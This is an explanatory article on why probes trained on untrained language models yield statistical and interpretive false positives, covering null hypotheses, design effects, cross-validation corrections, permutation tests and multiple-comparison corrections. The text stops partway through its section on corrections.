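# False positives when probes are tested on untrained language models

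## Probes, untrained models and two kinds of false positive

A probe is a small supervised model, usually a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The property may be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a film review or the latitude of a city. When a probe predicts the property well, researchers usually conclude that the language model represents it internally, and often also that the model learned to do so.

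Probes also score above chance on untrained language models, which have the same architecture as trained ones but random weights. These models have learned nothing from text, so they cannot reflect any experience of nouns or film reviews, yet ordinary significance tests on them often give significant results. Some of these results are statistical errors, which better statistics remove. Others are statistically correct but misinterpreted, and better statistics do not prevent the misinterpretation.

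### What a probe reads

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The numbers at any point are the model's activations, and the length of each list is the hidden size, $d$.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does not replace what it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the activations after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

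$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\big)$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the embedding of the input, the attention terms move information between positions in the text, and the MLP terms transform each position on its own. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) At every layer, the activations for a word therefore still contain the vector that identifies the word, mixed with everything the layers have added so far.

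A linear probe takes these activations and computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. To train one, a researcher runs labelled texts through the language model, records the activations at some layer, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the predictions match the labels as closely as they can. The language model itself stays frozen. For a property of a whole sentence, researchers often average the activations over its tokens first.

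A probe has to be scored on examples that were not used to fit it, because activations have many dimensions and labelled examples are few. If the hidden size is 4,096 and a researcher has only 100 labelled examples, a linear probe can fit those examples perfectly whether or not the activations have anything to do with the labels, so a perfect fit is not evidence that they do. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits its probe on a random 1,600 of 2,000 sentences and scores it on the other 400. Cross-validation repeats the split so that each part of the data is held out in turn.

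A high held-out score means that a simple function can recover the property from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the property. The score also does not show where the information came from, and tests on untrained models expose this second limitation.

### What "untrained" means

Before training begins, software fills each weight matrix of a network with random draws from a fixed distribution, a step called random initialisation. A different random seed gives a different network with the same architecture. An untrained model is one of these networks before any training.

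Researchers build untrained models in two ways. They either randomise all the weights, including the embeddings, or keep a trained model's embeddings and randomise only the layers above. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the study of neural networks, uses both methods. It reinitialises BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018. For Pythia-160m, a small open model, it randomises the transformer layers and keeps the learned embeddings fixed. A model of the second kind is only partly untrained, because its random layers receive whatever the trained embeddings encode about words.

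### Significance, level and realised rate

Suppose the 400 held-out sentences are half positive and half negative in sentiment, and a probe labels 220 of them correctly. Guessing would get about 200. A significance test asks whether luck could plausibly account for the difference. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that each answer is as good as a coin toss, and works out the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Under coin tossing the number of correct answers has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = 10$, which puts 220 two standard deviations out. The p-value is about 0.026. (This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.)

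The researcher chooses a nominal level in advance, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. In this example the threshold is 217 correct answers, an accuracy of 54.25%, so a probe's result can be significant even when the probe is barely better than guessing.

If the null hypothesis is true and the assumptions behind the calculation hold, the test will reject it in no more than about 5% of cases. Those rejections are false positives, and 5% is the stated false positive rate. The realised rate is how often the test actually rejects a true null hypothesis, which can be much higher. The coin-toss calculation assumes 400 separate pieces of evidence, so the p-value will be too small if the sentences come from only forty reviews. It will also be too small if someone tried twelve layers and reported the best. The following sections call a test naive if it compares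 accuracy with guessing and ignores dependence between observations, the number of tests run, or both.

The formula does not give the realised false positive rate. The direct way to find it is to build data in which the null hypothesis is true, run the entire analysis on them many times, and count the rejections. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, explicitly treat a probe-based audit for social bias as a hypothesis test and check its realised rate this way. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* uses a rougher method. Probes fitted at a position before the critical part of the sentence gave results between −2.62% and 1.65%, so the study added a 5% threshold to its significance test as a conservative allowance for false positives. This threshold guards against tiny effects but does not measure the error rate.

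### The salmon in the scanner

The best-known demonstration of a realised false positive rate that is too high comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They asked it to determine what emotion the person in each photograph was feeling.

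Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal from each one over time. Bennett and colleagues compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if the p-value was below 0.001. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, some of them in a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity. Even with a threshold this low, 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives when every test works as intended. When they repeated the analysis with corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

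Bennett and colleagues were criticizing a common practice. In the longer journal version, published under the same title, they counted how many papers from 2008 had applied such corrections. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 (74%) had, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a blog post at the time, Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credited it with changing how people in the field thought about corrections.

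*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* borrows the name for a narrow case, in which a researcher runs a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. Its first example uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each layer, the analysis averages the activations over each sentence, extracts their principal components (the main directions in which they vary), and correlates every component with the sentiment label. Several of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. A simple probe on the same network also reaches what the paper calls nontrivial cross-validated accuracy.

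The analogy with the salmon is good but imperfect. The photographs could not affect the salmon's tissue, so any match between its signals and the task had to be noise. The random BERT does receive the sentences, so every activation is a function of the words, and words such as "awful" and "superb" have a real connection with a review's sentiment. A network can therefore contain information about sentiment without having a mechanism for it. The paper acknowledges this by describing the example as a mixture of estimation error, including missing corrections for many tests, and a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims.

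### Two ways to be wrong

Two cleaner examples pull that mixture apart.

Suppose we keep the same untrained network and film reviews but replace the real sentiment labels with coin tosses. No feature of a review is now related to its label, so the null hypothesis is true. If a test indicates that the activations predict the labels, that result is a statistical false positive. The same error can occur with a fully trained model, because the null hypothesis is true whatever the network's weights are.

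If the labels are instead part-of-speech tags, which classify each word as a noun, a verb, a determiner and so on, a probe can beat guessing even on an untrained model. In English, "the" is a determiner nearly everywhere it occurs, and "happiness" is a noun. An untrained model gives each entry in its vocabulary its own random embedding, the same one at every occurrence, and the running sum carries that embedding up through the layers. The embeddings are arbitrary but differ from one another, so a probe with enough tagged examples can learn which vectors go with which tag. It will tag new sentences well as long as they consist mostly of words it met in training. A test against guessing will correctly reject the null hypothesis, because the activations do carry information about the tags. Concluding from this result that the network has learned parts of speech is an interpretive false positive.

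Probes can score very high on untrained models. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind the 2019 paper of nearly the same name, reports results for probes on ELMo, an early language model, and on a baseline with random representations. With a small neural network as the probe, accuracy on part-of-speech tags was 97.1% for the baseline and 97.0% for the second layer of the trained ELMo. The post uses "false positive" for the interpretive mistake of saying a network learned something it did not, while Bennett and colleagues use it for the statistical one. The post also points out that nobody says a camera has learned to classify images just because someone can train a classifier on its pictures.

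Whether the part-of-speech result is a false positive depends on how it is interpreted. A linear function can recover the tags from the activations of both the trained and the untrained model, so it is true that the tags are decodable. The mistake is to take the result as evidence that training put them there.

### The chance null and the training null

Each claim needs its own null hypothesis. Write $X$ for a text, $Y$ for its label and $h_\theta(X)$ for the activations of a network with weights $\theta$. The chance null is the hypothesis that the activations carry no information about the label:

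$$P\big(Y \mid h_\theta(X)\big) = P(Y)$$

Under this assumption, knowing the activations doesn't change the probability of any label, so no probe can be expected to do better than the best guess made without them.

The training null concerns the score of the probe. Write $S(\theta)$ for the held-out score that a given probing procedure obtains from a network with weights $\theta$. The training null is the hypothesis that the trained model's score is what the same architecture would give with random weights:

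$$S(\theta_{\text{trained}}) \sim S(\theta_{\text{random}}), \qquad \theta_{\text{random}} \text{ drawn by random initialisation}$$

Here $\sim$ means "has the same distribution as". To test this hypothesis, a researcher probes many randomly reinitialised copies of the network and checks whether the trained model's score stands out from theirs.

With coin-toss labels, the chance null and the training null are both true of any network. With part-of-speech tags, the chance null is false even for an untrained network, so rejecting it is not evidence about training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes of its part-of-speech experiment that when the training null is not rejected, a layer may still hold plenty of information about the tags, because the comparison with random counterparts measures only what training added to the score. Trained and untrained networks can also get equal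 scores for different reasons, as Stanford NLP argues for ELMo using control tasks. In these tasks, each word gets an arbitrary label that a probe can only memorise.

A false-positive rate for probes on untrained models can't be interpreted without knowing which null hypothesis was tested, because the same networks can produce very different percentages. Suppose a researcher draws a thousand untrained networks and runs a probe on each at the 5% level. With coin-toss labels and a sound test of the chance null, about 50 results will be significant, and with a naive test perhaps many more. With part-of-speech tags and a reasonable amount of data, nearly all thousand will be significant, but none of these rejections is a statistical error. If the researcher tests the training null instead, about 50 will be significant with either set of labels, because each network is just another random draw.

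## Theory and simulation: how a single test exceeds its stated error rate

When labels are assigned by coin toss, a naive test can reject the chance null several times more often than its nominal 5%. The usual cause is that the test underestimates the standard error, the typical amount by which a probe's score would vary from one dataset to another if the probe were only guessing. A score that differs from chance only by luck can then appear significant. For one probe on one layer, it is often easy to calculate how many extra rejections this causes. The calculations concern the chance null, so they apply to both trained and untrained models.

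### Small excesses and large samples

When a task has two equally common labels, the usual test of a probe's accuracy on $n$ held-out items is the binomial test, here in its normal approximation:

$$z = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error of accuracy under random guessing. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis of chance accuracy when $z$ exceeds 1.645. A probe with a poor accuracy of 52% gets $z = 0.9$ on 500 test items, so the test does not reject the null. With 10,000 items, the same accuracy gives $z = 4$ and a p-value of about 0.00003.

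If the items are independent and guessing would score 50%, then 52% accuracy on 10,000 items is strong evidence of some association, however trivial, and rejecting the null hypothesis is not an error. But a large sample also makes the test sensitive to small mistakes in the baseline. Suppose that 52% of the labels are positive and the probe has learned to always answer "positive". Its answers don't depend on the activations, so they give no evidence that the activations carry information about the labels. A test against 50% will still reject the null about 23% of the time with 500 items and about 99% of the time with 10,000.

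The right baseline here is the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. Researchers can also use a measure that doesn't depend on class proportions, such as the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, trained probes on randomly generated vectors for ten linguistic tasks, so the probes could learn only the class proportions. The average AUC was within 0.002 of 0.5 on every task.

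### Tokens that share a sentence

The binomial formula also assumes that $n$ items are $n$ separate pieces of evidence. Researchers often probe individual tokens, and tokens come in sentences. If a sentence has $m$ tokens, the probe's results on them each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$, then the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

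The variance of the sum of the results contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$, and dividing by $m^2$ gives the formula. The term in brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which the binomial test understates the variance.

If sentences are 20 tokens long and the correlation between tokens in the same sentence is only 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so 10,000 tokens carry about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. The true standard error is $\sqrt{2.9} \approx 1.7$ times the one in the formula. Rejecting at $z > 1.645$ therefore means rejecting at $1.645/1.7 \approx 0.97$ true standard errors, which chance alone exceeds about 17% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the false positive rate is about 31%. This rate can't exceed 50% in a one-sided test, because a guesser scores below chance half the time, but it can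 approach 100% in a two-sided test.

The correlation $\rho$ is between the probe being right on one token and being right on another. When the two labels are equally common and unrelated to the predictions, $\rho$ is the correlation between the tokens' labels multiplied by the correlation between the probe's predictions for them. If each token's label is a separate coin toss, $\rho$ is zero however similar the activations are, and the binomial test on a held-out set is valid. If each token takes the sentiment label of its review, tokens from the same review have identical labels, and $\rho$ equals the correlation between their predictions. That correlation can be high even in an untrained model, because tokens from one review share a vocabulary and random attention layers still mix information between positions.

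Adding sentences does not help, because the design effect depends on $m$ and $\rho$, not on the number of sentences. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, demonstrates this with simulated sensor data, in which recordings are grouped by person as tokens are grouped by sentence. Each simulated person has one health label and 8 to 30 recordings. The recordings have 12 features, which vary more between people than within one person and, in the null condition, are unrelated to the label. A test that treated every recording as independent rejected the null in 70% of simulations with 20 people, 77% with 40 and 80% with 80.

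Alve also tried bootstrap intervals, which estimate the standard error by repeatedly resampling the data. Resampling recordings gave almost the same rates as the naive test. Resampling people lowered the rate to between 10% and 17%, which is still too high, because that bootstrap treats the fitted classifier's predictions as fixed. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 simulations, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages.

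*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) gives an example from a real language model, GPT-2-small, a trained model with 124 million parameters. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each of three suspected types of hallucination. The prompts were vague openings such as "It is", ambiguous ones such as "She picked up the bat and", and openings full of obscure or invented technical terms. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. One measure was how closely the activations matched the nearest of several clusters. A test on about 900 tokens per type found a difference between the ambiguous and technical prompts in 80% of runs, but a test on the 15 prompt averages per type found it in 5%. Across all the measures, Korun reports inflation of 4 to 16 times.

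These ratios show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of unit. They are not false positive rates, because nobody knows whether the null hypothesis is true for these prompts, and a test on 15 averages will also miss many real differences. The choice of unit also mattered in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), which used 64 overlapping subsamples of a model's activations. Treating them as independent drove the p-values far below 0.05, so the study reported effect sizes at a coarser level instead.

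### Folds and seeds

Researchers often score a probe by cross-validation. Ten folds give ten accuracies, but these are not independent, as a t-test assumes, because any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds.

Under the chance null, each sentence's label is a coin toss. Suppose two sentences, A and B, have nearly identical activations and fall into different folds. When A is held out, B is in the training data, so the probe leans towards B's label, and vice versa. If A and B happen to have the same label, the probe will tend to get both right, and otherwise it will tend to get both wrong, so its results on the two folds are dependent.

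For $K$ scores with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$ between any two, the variance of the mean is $\frac{\sigma^2}{K}[1 + (K-1)r]$, which is the design effect again. The sample variance $S^2$, which the t-test uses to estimate $\sigma^2$, comes out at only $(1-r)\sigma^2$ on average, because scores that rise and fall together look less variable than they are. The true variance of the mean therefore exceeds the t-test's estimate by a factor of

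$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{1-r} = 1 + \frac{Kr}{1-r}$$

With ten folds and $r = 0.1$, the factor is 2.1, and a one-sided 5% test rejects about 12% of the time if the scores are roughly normal. Repeating the cross-validation five times with new splits gives 50 scores. If $r$ stays at 0.1, the factor rises to 6.6 and the rejection rate to about 26%. Extra repeats shrink the t-test's standard error, but the true variance of the mean score cannot fall below $r\sigma^2$, because the repeats add no new data.

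The standard repair is a correction from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. For $J$ splits with $n_{\text{train}}$ training and $n_{\text{test}}$ test items, it replaces the usual variance estimate $S^2/J$ with

$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) S^2$$

The second term does not shrink as $J$ grows. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 50 splits, each comparing two algorithms on the same data. The average difference is 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.040, and the test sets are one ninth the size of the training sets. The ordinary t-test gives $t = 4.42$ and $p = 0.000055$, while the corrected test gives $t = 1.73$ and $p = 0.091$. With the same average and standard deviation, even an unlimited number of splits would only raise the corrected $t$ to 1.875, which is not significant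 at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

In an earlier conference version of their paper, Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by simulation. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples from a letter recognition database of 20,000 and ran several tests at a nominal level of 10%. The ordinary t-test over 15 splits had an error rate they called "ridiculously high", while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below. The gap between the two tests can be extreme in practice. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study of brain imaging models, reports uncorrected p-values between roughly $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-56}$ alongside corrected ones, and calls the uncorrected values unreliable because of the overlap.

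The correction is an approximation because it assumes that the correlation is $r = n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}} + n_{\text{train}})$, or 0.1 with ten folds. Researchers can't simply replace this with a value estimated from the folds, because no unbiased estimator of the correlation exists, as *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, points out. If the true correlation is smaller than assumed, the corrected test will be too cautious. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) derives such a case for a related class of tests, and adds that no variance correction helps when the score's distribution isn't close to normal.

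Random seeds raise the same issue in a purer form. A new seed may change the split or the probe's starting weights, but it doesn't add any sentences. Klubička and Kelleher retrained each probe 50 times and put a 99% confidence interval around the average. Such an interval describes how much the average depends on the seeds, and says little about what would happen with other sentences. In one condition, they averaged the word embeddings in each sentence, randomised the length of the resulting vector, and asked a probe whether two neighbouring words had changed places. Averaging discards word order, so the chance null should hold almost exactly. The AUC was 0.5034, with an interval of ±0.0024 that excludes 0.5. (One miss among dozens of intervals proves little, and Klubička and Kelleher did not count it as a finding, because the interval overlapped those of their random baselines.)

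Drawing a new untrained network for each run does not solve the problem either if the sentences and labels stay the same. If the positive reviews in a sample happen to contain the word "train" more often than the negative ones, a probe can pick up that chance difference from almost any random network.

### When a label permutation test is exact

A label permutation test does away with the formula for the standard error. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe, records its score and repeats this $B$ times. If $b$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

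$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning*, 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labelling, which gives $p = 0.005$.

The test assumes exchangeability, which means that, given the activations, every arrangement of the labels that the shuffling can produce was as likely as the one that occurred. If so, the real score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ scores, and its chance of landing in the top 5% is at most 5%. This holds in small samples and does not assume normality. Overlapping training sets do not invalidate the test, because the shuffled runs have the same overlaps as the real one.

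Grouped data break exchangeability. If 400 sentences come from forty reviews and each sentence has its review's label, shuffling the 400 labels one by one mixes positive and negative sentences within a review, which could never happen in the real data. The shuffled scores then vary less than the real score would under the null, so the test rejects too often, for the same reason as the binomial test. Shuffling the forty review labels and giving each sentence its review's new label fixes this. In Alve's simulations, a permutation test that shuffled whole people rejected a true null in 10% of cases at the smallest sample size and in 3.3% and 2.5% at the other two. The 10% has a confidence interval of 3% to 24%, so it is compatible with the nominal 5%. The test had less power than the person-level bootstrap, whose error rate was inflated. With 20 people and a real effect, the permutation test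 detected the effect in 25% of simulations and the bootstrap in 37.5%.

Datasets built from templates need a different restriction on shuffling. Many contain matched pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", of which exactly one is true. For these, valid shuffles only swap labels within pairs. Shuffling labels freely can make the test too conservative. If one sentence of a pair is in the training data and the other is in the test set, a probe on an untrained network may learn to associate "Paris" with "true" and get the test sentence wrong. Its accuracy under the null can then fall below 50%, while the freely shuffled scores centre on 50%.

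If no set of shuffles satisfies exchangeability, the guarantee weakens. For linear regression, *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) shows that the error rate still has an upper bound, but the bound depends on how much shuffling changes the distribution of the noise, which researchers seldom know for real data.

The shuffled runs must also repeat every step that used the labels. Alve simulated an analyst who tries eight classifiers and reports the best. The permutation test rejected a true null 24% of the time when it refitted only the best classifier, but 4% of the time when it repeated the whole search for every shuffle. For a probe, the steps to repeat include tuning the regularisation, choosing the layer (a form of multiple testing), and dividing the data into folds if the division balances the labels. The test cannot account for choices that a researcher made earlier while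 exploring the same data.

Refitting thousands of probes takes time, so some studies keep the predictions fixed and shuffle only the labels used for scoring. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of image models in pathology, does this 10,000 times within each fold and states that the procedure doesn't re-estimate the variability from training. On a single held-out set, the shortcut is exact if the labels are exchangeable, because the probe's predictions don't depend on the held-out labels. In cross-validation, each label is used once for testing and several times for training, so the predictions in one fold depend on the labels in the others. Shuffling labels against fixed predictions ignores this dependence and therefore misses the extra variance from pairs of sentences like A and B.

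### Hai and Li's calibration on noise

Hai and Li, whose bias audit treats probing as a hypothesis test, measured how large that extra variance is. Their starting point is the standard deviation of the AUC under the chance null for a single held-out set with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples:

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}$$

The formula is exact for scores without ties, but it doesn't strictly apply to their audit, which uses five-fold cross-validation, pools the held-out scores and averages the AUC over five seeds. In experiment E9, they replaced the language model's activations with random noise and ran the full procedure with the same grouped folds, seeds and logistic regression probes. Noise has no connection with any label, so every rejection is a statistical false positive. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for most settings and 400 times for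 the wider features.

They compared three versions of the test. The first divides $\sigma_0$ by $\sqrt{5}$, as if the five seeds were independent experiments, the second uses $\sigma_0$ unchanged, and the third multiplies it by 1.4. With 300 balanced examples, the AUC needed for significance is about 0.525, 0.555 and 0.577 respectively. The table shows some of their results. "Paired share" is the proportion of examples that come in matched pairs with opposite labels, and "inflation" is the measured standard deviation divided by $\sigma_0$.

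| Features | Examples | Paired share | Inflation | Rate with $\sigma_0/\sqrt{5}$ | Rate with $\sigma_0$ | Rate with $1.4\sigma_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.17 | 24.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 100 | 1 | 1.20 | 31.6% | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| 64 | 300 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 27.0% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| 64 | 300 | 1 | 1.22 | 27.1% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 23.2% | 8.1% | 1.8% |
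| 768 | 300 | 0.3 | 1.26 | 22.3% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 768 | 300 | 1 | 1.31 | 27.8% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 64 | 1,000, with duplicates | 1 | 1.92 | 37.3% | 21.8% | 12.0% |

Excluding the row with duplicates, treating the seeds as independent produced false positives in 22% to 32% of runs across all settings. Using $\sigma_0$ unchanged gave 6.7% to 11%, and the 1.4 multiplier gave 1.7% to 4.1%. The average AUC stayed within 0.007 of 0.5, so the false positives arose because the scores varied more than the formula predicted, not because the probes systematically beat chance. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times $\sigma_0$ and the scores are normal, a rough calculation gives similar rejection rates of about 27%, 9% and 3% for the three tests.

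In the last row, Hai and Li deliberately broke the procedure by sampling 1,000 examples from a pool of 680, so that some appeared more than once. Even the calibrated test then rejected 12% of the time. They chose a multiplier of 1.4 to cover the largest inflation in the sound settings with some margin. Keeping the same power with this multiplier takes about twice as many test items ($1.4^2 = 1.96$). They note that a researcher can avoid the multiplier by using one held-out split, for which $\sigma_0$ is exact.

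The features in this experiment are noise, whereas an untrained language model's activations depend on the words in the text and cluster by topic and template, so the inflation there could be larger or smaller. The 1.4 multiplier is specific to Hai and Li's procedure and would need checking before use with another. A more relevant experiment for untrained models would feed real sentences through random networks, assign random labels in the same groups as the real ones, and count the rejections. The existing experiment also covers only two feature widths, too few to settle whether hidden size matters.

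### Fifteen prompts or thirty

A test can use the right unit and still give a false positive, and repeating it with new seeds may make the result look reliable. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) returned to GPT-2-small and the three types of prompt, this time rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. One measure, an entropy, describes how evenly an activation's similarity is spread over the clusters. With the original 15 prompts per type, a test on prompt averages found a difference between the types in 18 of 20 seeds. The two strongest pairwise differences also pointed in the same direction in all 20.

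Korun then added 15 more varied prompts per type. The entropy result was now significant in 5% of seeds, about the rate expected by chance. The original prompts had happened to differ along the few directions in which GPT-2's activations vary most.

The 20 seeds could not have exposed this, because they changed the generated text but not the prompts. If the sets of prompts differ by accident, nearly every run will show that difference, so 18 significant results out of 20 are closer to one piece of evidence than to 18. The difference may also have been real for prompts like the first 15 and disappeared because the new ones were of a broader kind. Either way, the result didn't generalise. With the larger set, a rescaled version of the cluster-match measure still separated the ambiguous prompts from the technical ones in 60% of seeds, so the token-level difference that Korun had earlier dismissed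 as an artefact may have contained some signal. Korun's study used a trained model and compared averages instead of fitting a probe, but researchers who test a probe on one small set of sentences can be misled by the same kind of accident, however many seeds they run.

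## Many layers, many tests: what multiple-comparison corrections remove

A single test can exceed its nominal rate because its standard error is wrong. A study that runs many tests will produce false positives even if every standard error is right, because each test has its own 5% chance of rejecting a true null. If $m$ tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, the probability of at least one rejection at level $\alpha$ is

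$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

When every null hypothesis is true, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 49% for 13 independent tests and 99.4% for 100. The expected number of false positives in $m$ tests at level $\alpha$ is $\alpha m$, whether or not the tests are independent.

The number of tests in a probing study grows quickly because the choices multiply. BERT has 12 layers, or 13 sets of activations counting the embeddings, so three tasks and two ways of averaging over tokens require 78 probes. *Where meaning lives* (2026) fits a separate regression for every combination of word property, model, layer and method of extracting the activations, and marks the best layer for each model and property. Studies of smaller components run many more tests. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) searched 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, 1,024 of them attention heads, the units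 that work in parallel inside each attention layer.

Trying different probe settings also adds tests, though researchers seldom count them. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats picking the analysis with the smallest p-value as a multiple-testing problem. Alve's simulated analyst had this problem after trying eight classifiers and reporting the best.

### The random BERT as a grid of tests

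The film-review demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has the same problem, because it correlates a random BERT's principal components with sentiment at every layer. According to the figure caption in the current version, the correlations with uncorrected p-values below 0.05 would probably not remain significant after standard Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

An imaginary grid of 13 layers by 20 components shows why. It contains 260 tests, so with coin-toss labels we should expect 13 false positives. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only about 0.11 in either direction is significant, which means that the component accounts for little more than 1% of the variance in the labels. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to $0.05/260 = 0.00019$, and a correlation then has to reach about 0.21. (The actual demonstration used real labels, so some of its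 correlations may be genuine.)

The 13 false positives would probably not be spread evenly over the grid. Principal components within a layer are uncorrelated with one another, but neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, because each layer adds to what it receives. In the extreme case where all 13 layers have identical components, the grid contains only 20 different tests. The expected number of false positives is still 13, but the chance of getting any falls from nearly 100% to 64%, and every accidental correlation appears in all 13 layers. A component that correlates with sentiment in every layer would then be a single coincidence, even though it looks like a robust finding.

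### Reporting only the best layer

If a paper reports only its best layer, readers cannot see how many tests led to the result. In the earlier example of 400 held-out sentences, a single probe needs 54.25% accuracy to be significant. If the labels were coin tosses and the 13 layers were independent, the best layer would average about 54.2% and pass the test about half the time.

Choosing the layer with the best test score also inflates that score, even if the information is real, because the layer's lead is partly due to chance. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this inflation in models of brain-wave recordings, with both trained and random weights. Across 36 combinations of model, initialisation and benchmark, choosing the layer on the test data raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, compared with choosing it on separate validation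 data. In nine of the combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output when the layer was chosen on test data, but fell clearly below it when the layer was chosen on validation data.

The inflation from picking the best layer can also be small. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. The best score among 12 layers exceeded their corrected estimate by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The inflation depends on how much the scores vary by chance, so a figure from one study can't be used to adjust another.

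Acharya and colleagues got their corrected estimate by choosing the layer for each test fold using the other folds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation within the training data, so the evaluation sets cannot influence the choice. A researcher who chooses the layer this way and then tests only that layer on fresh data has one test to report and doesn't need to correct for the number of layers.

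*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) calls reporting only the peak "opportunistic" and gives the fraction of layers with a significant effect after correction. The fraction is more informative, but it can still be large because of one coincidence shared by many similar layers.

### Four corrections on six p-values

Corrections for multiple tests limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero when nothing is rejected. The two rates are equal if every null hypothesis is true, because any rejection is then false, but they differ when some effects are real.

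Suppose that probes on six layers give p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.014, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.600. Without correction, five are significant at the 5% level. The table shows the threshold each p-value must meet under each of four corrections. The last column depends on an assumption explained below.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Maximum statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.015 |
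| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.015 |
| 0.014 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.015 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.015 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.015 |
| 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.015 |
| Significant layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with $\alpha/m$, here $0.05/6 = 0.0083$, and only the first is below that threshold. It controls the family-wise error rate because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. This holds however the tests depend on each other.

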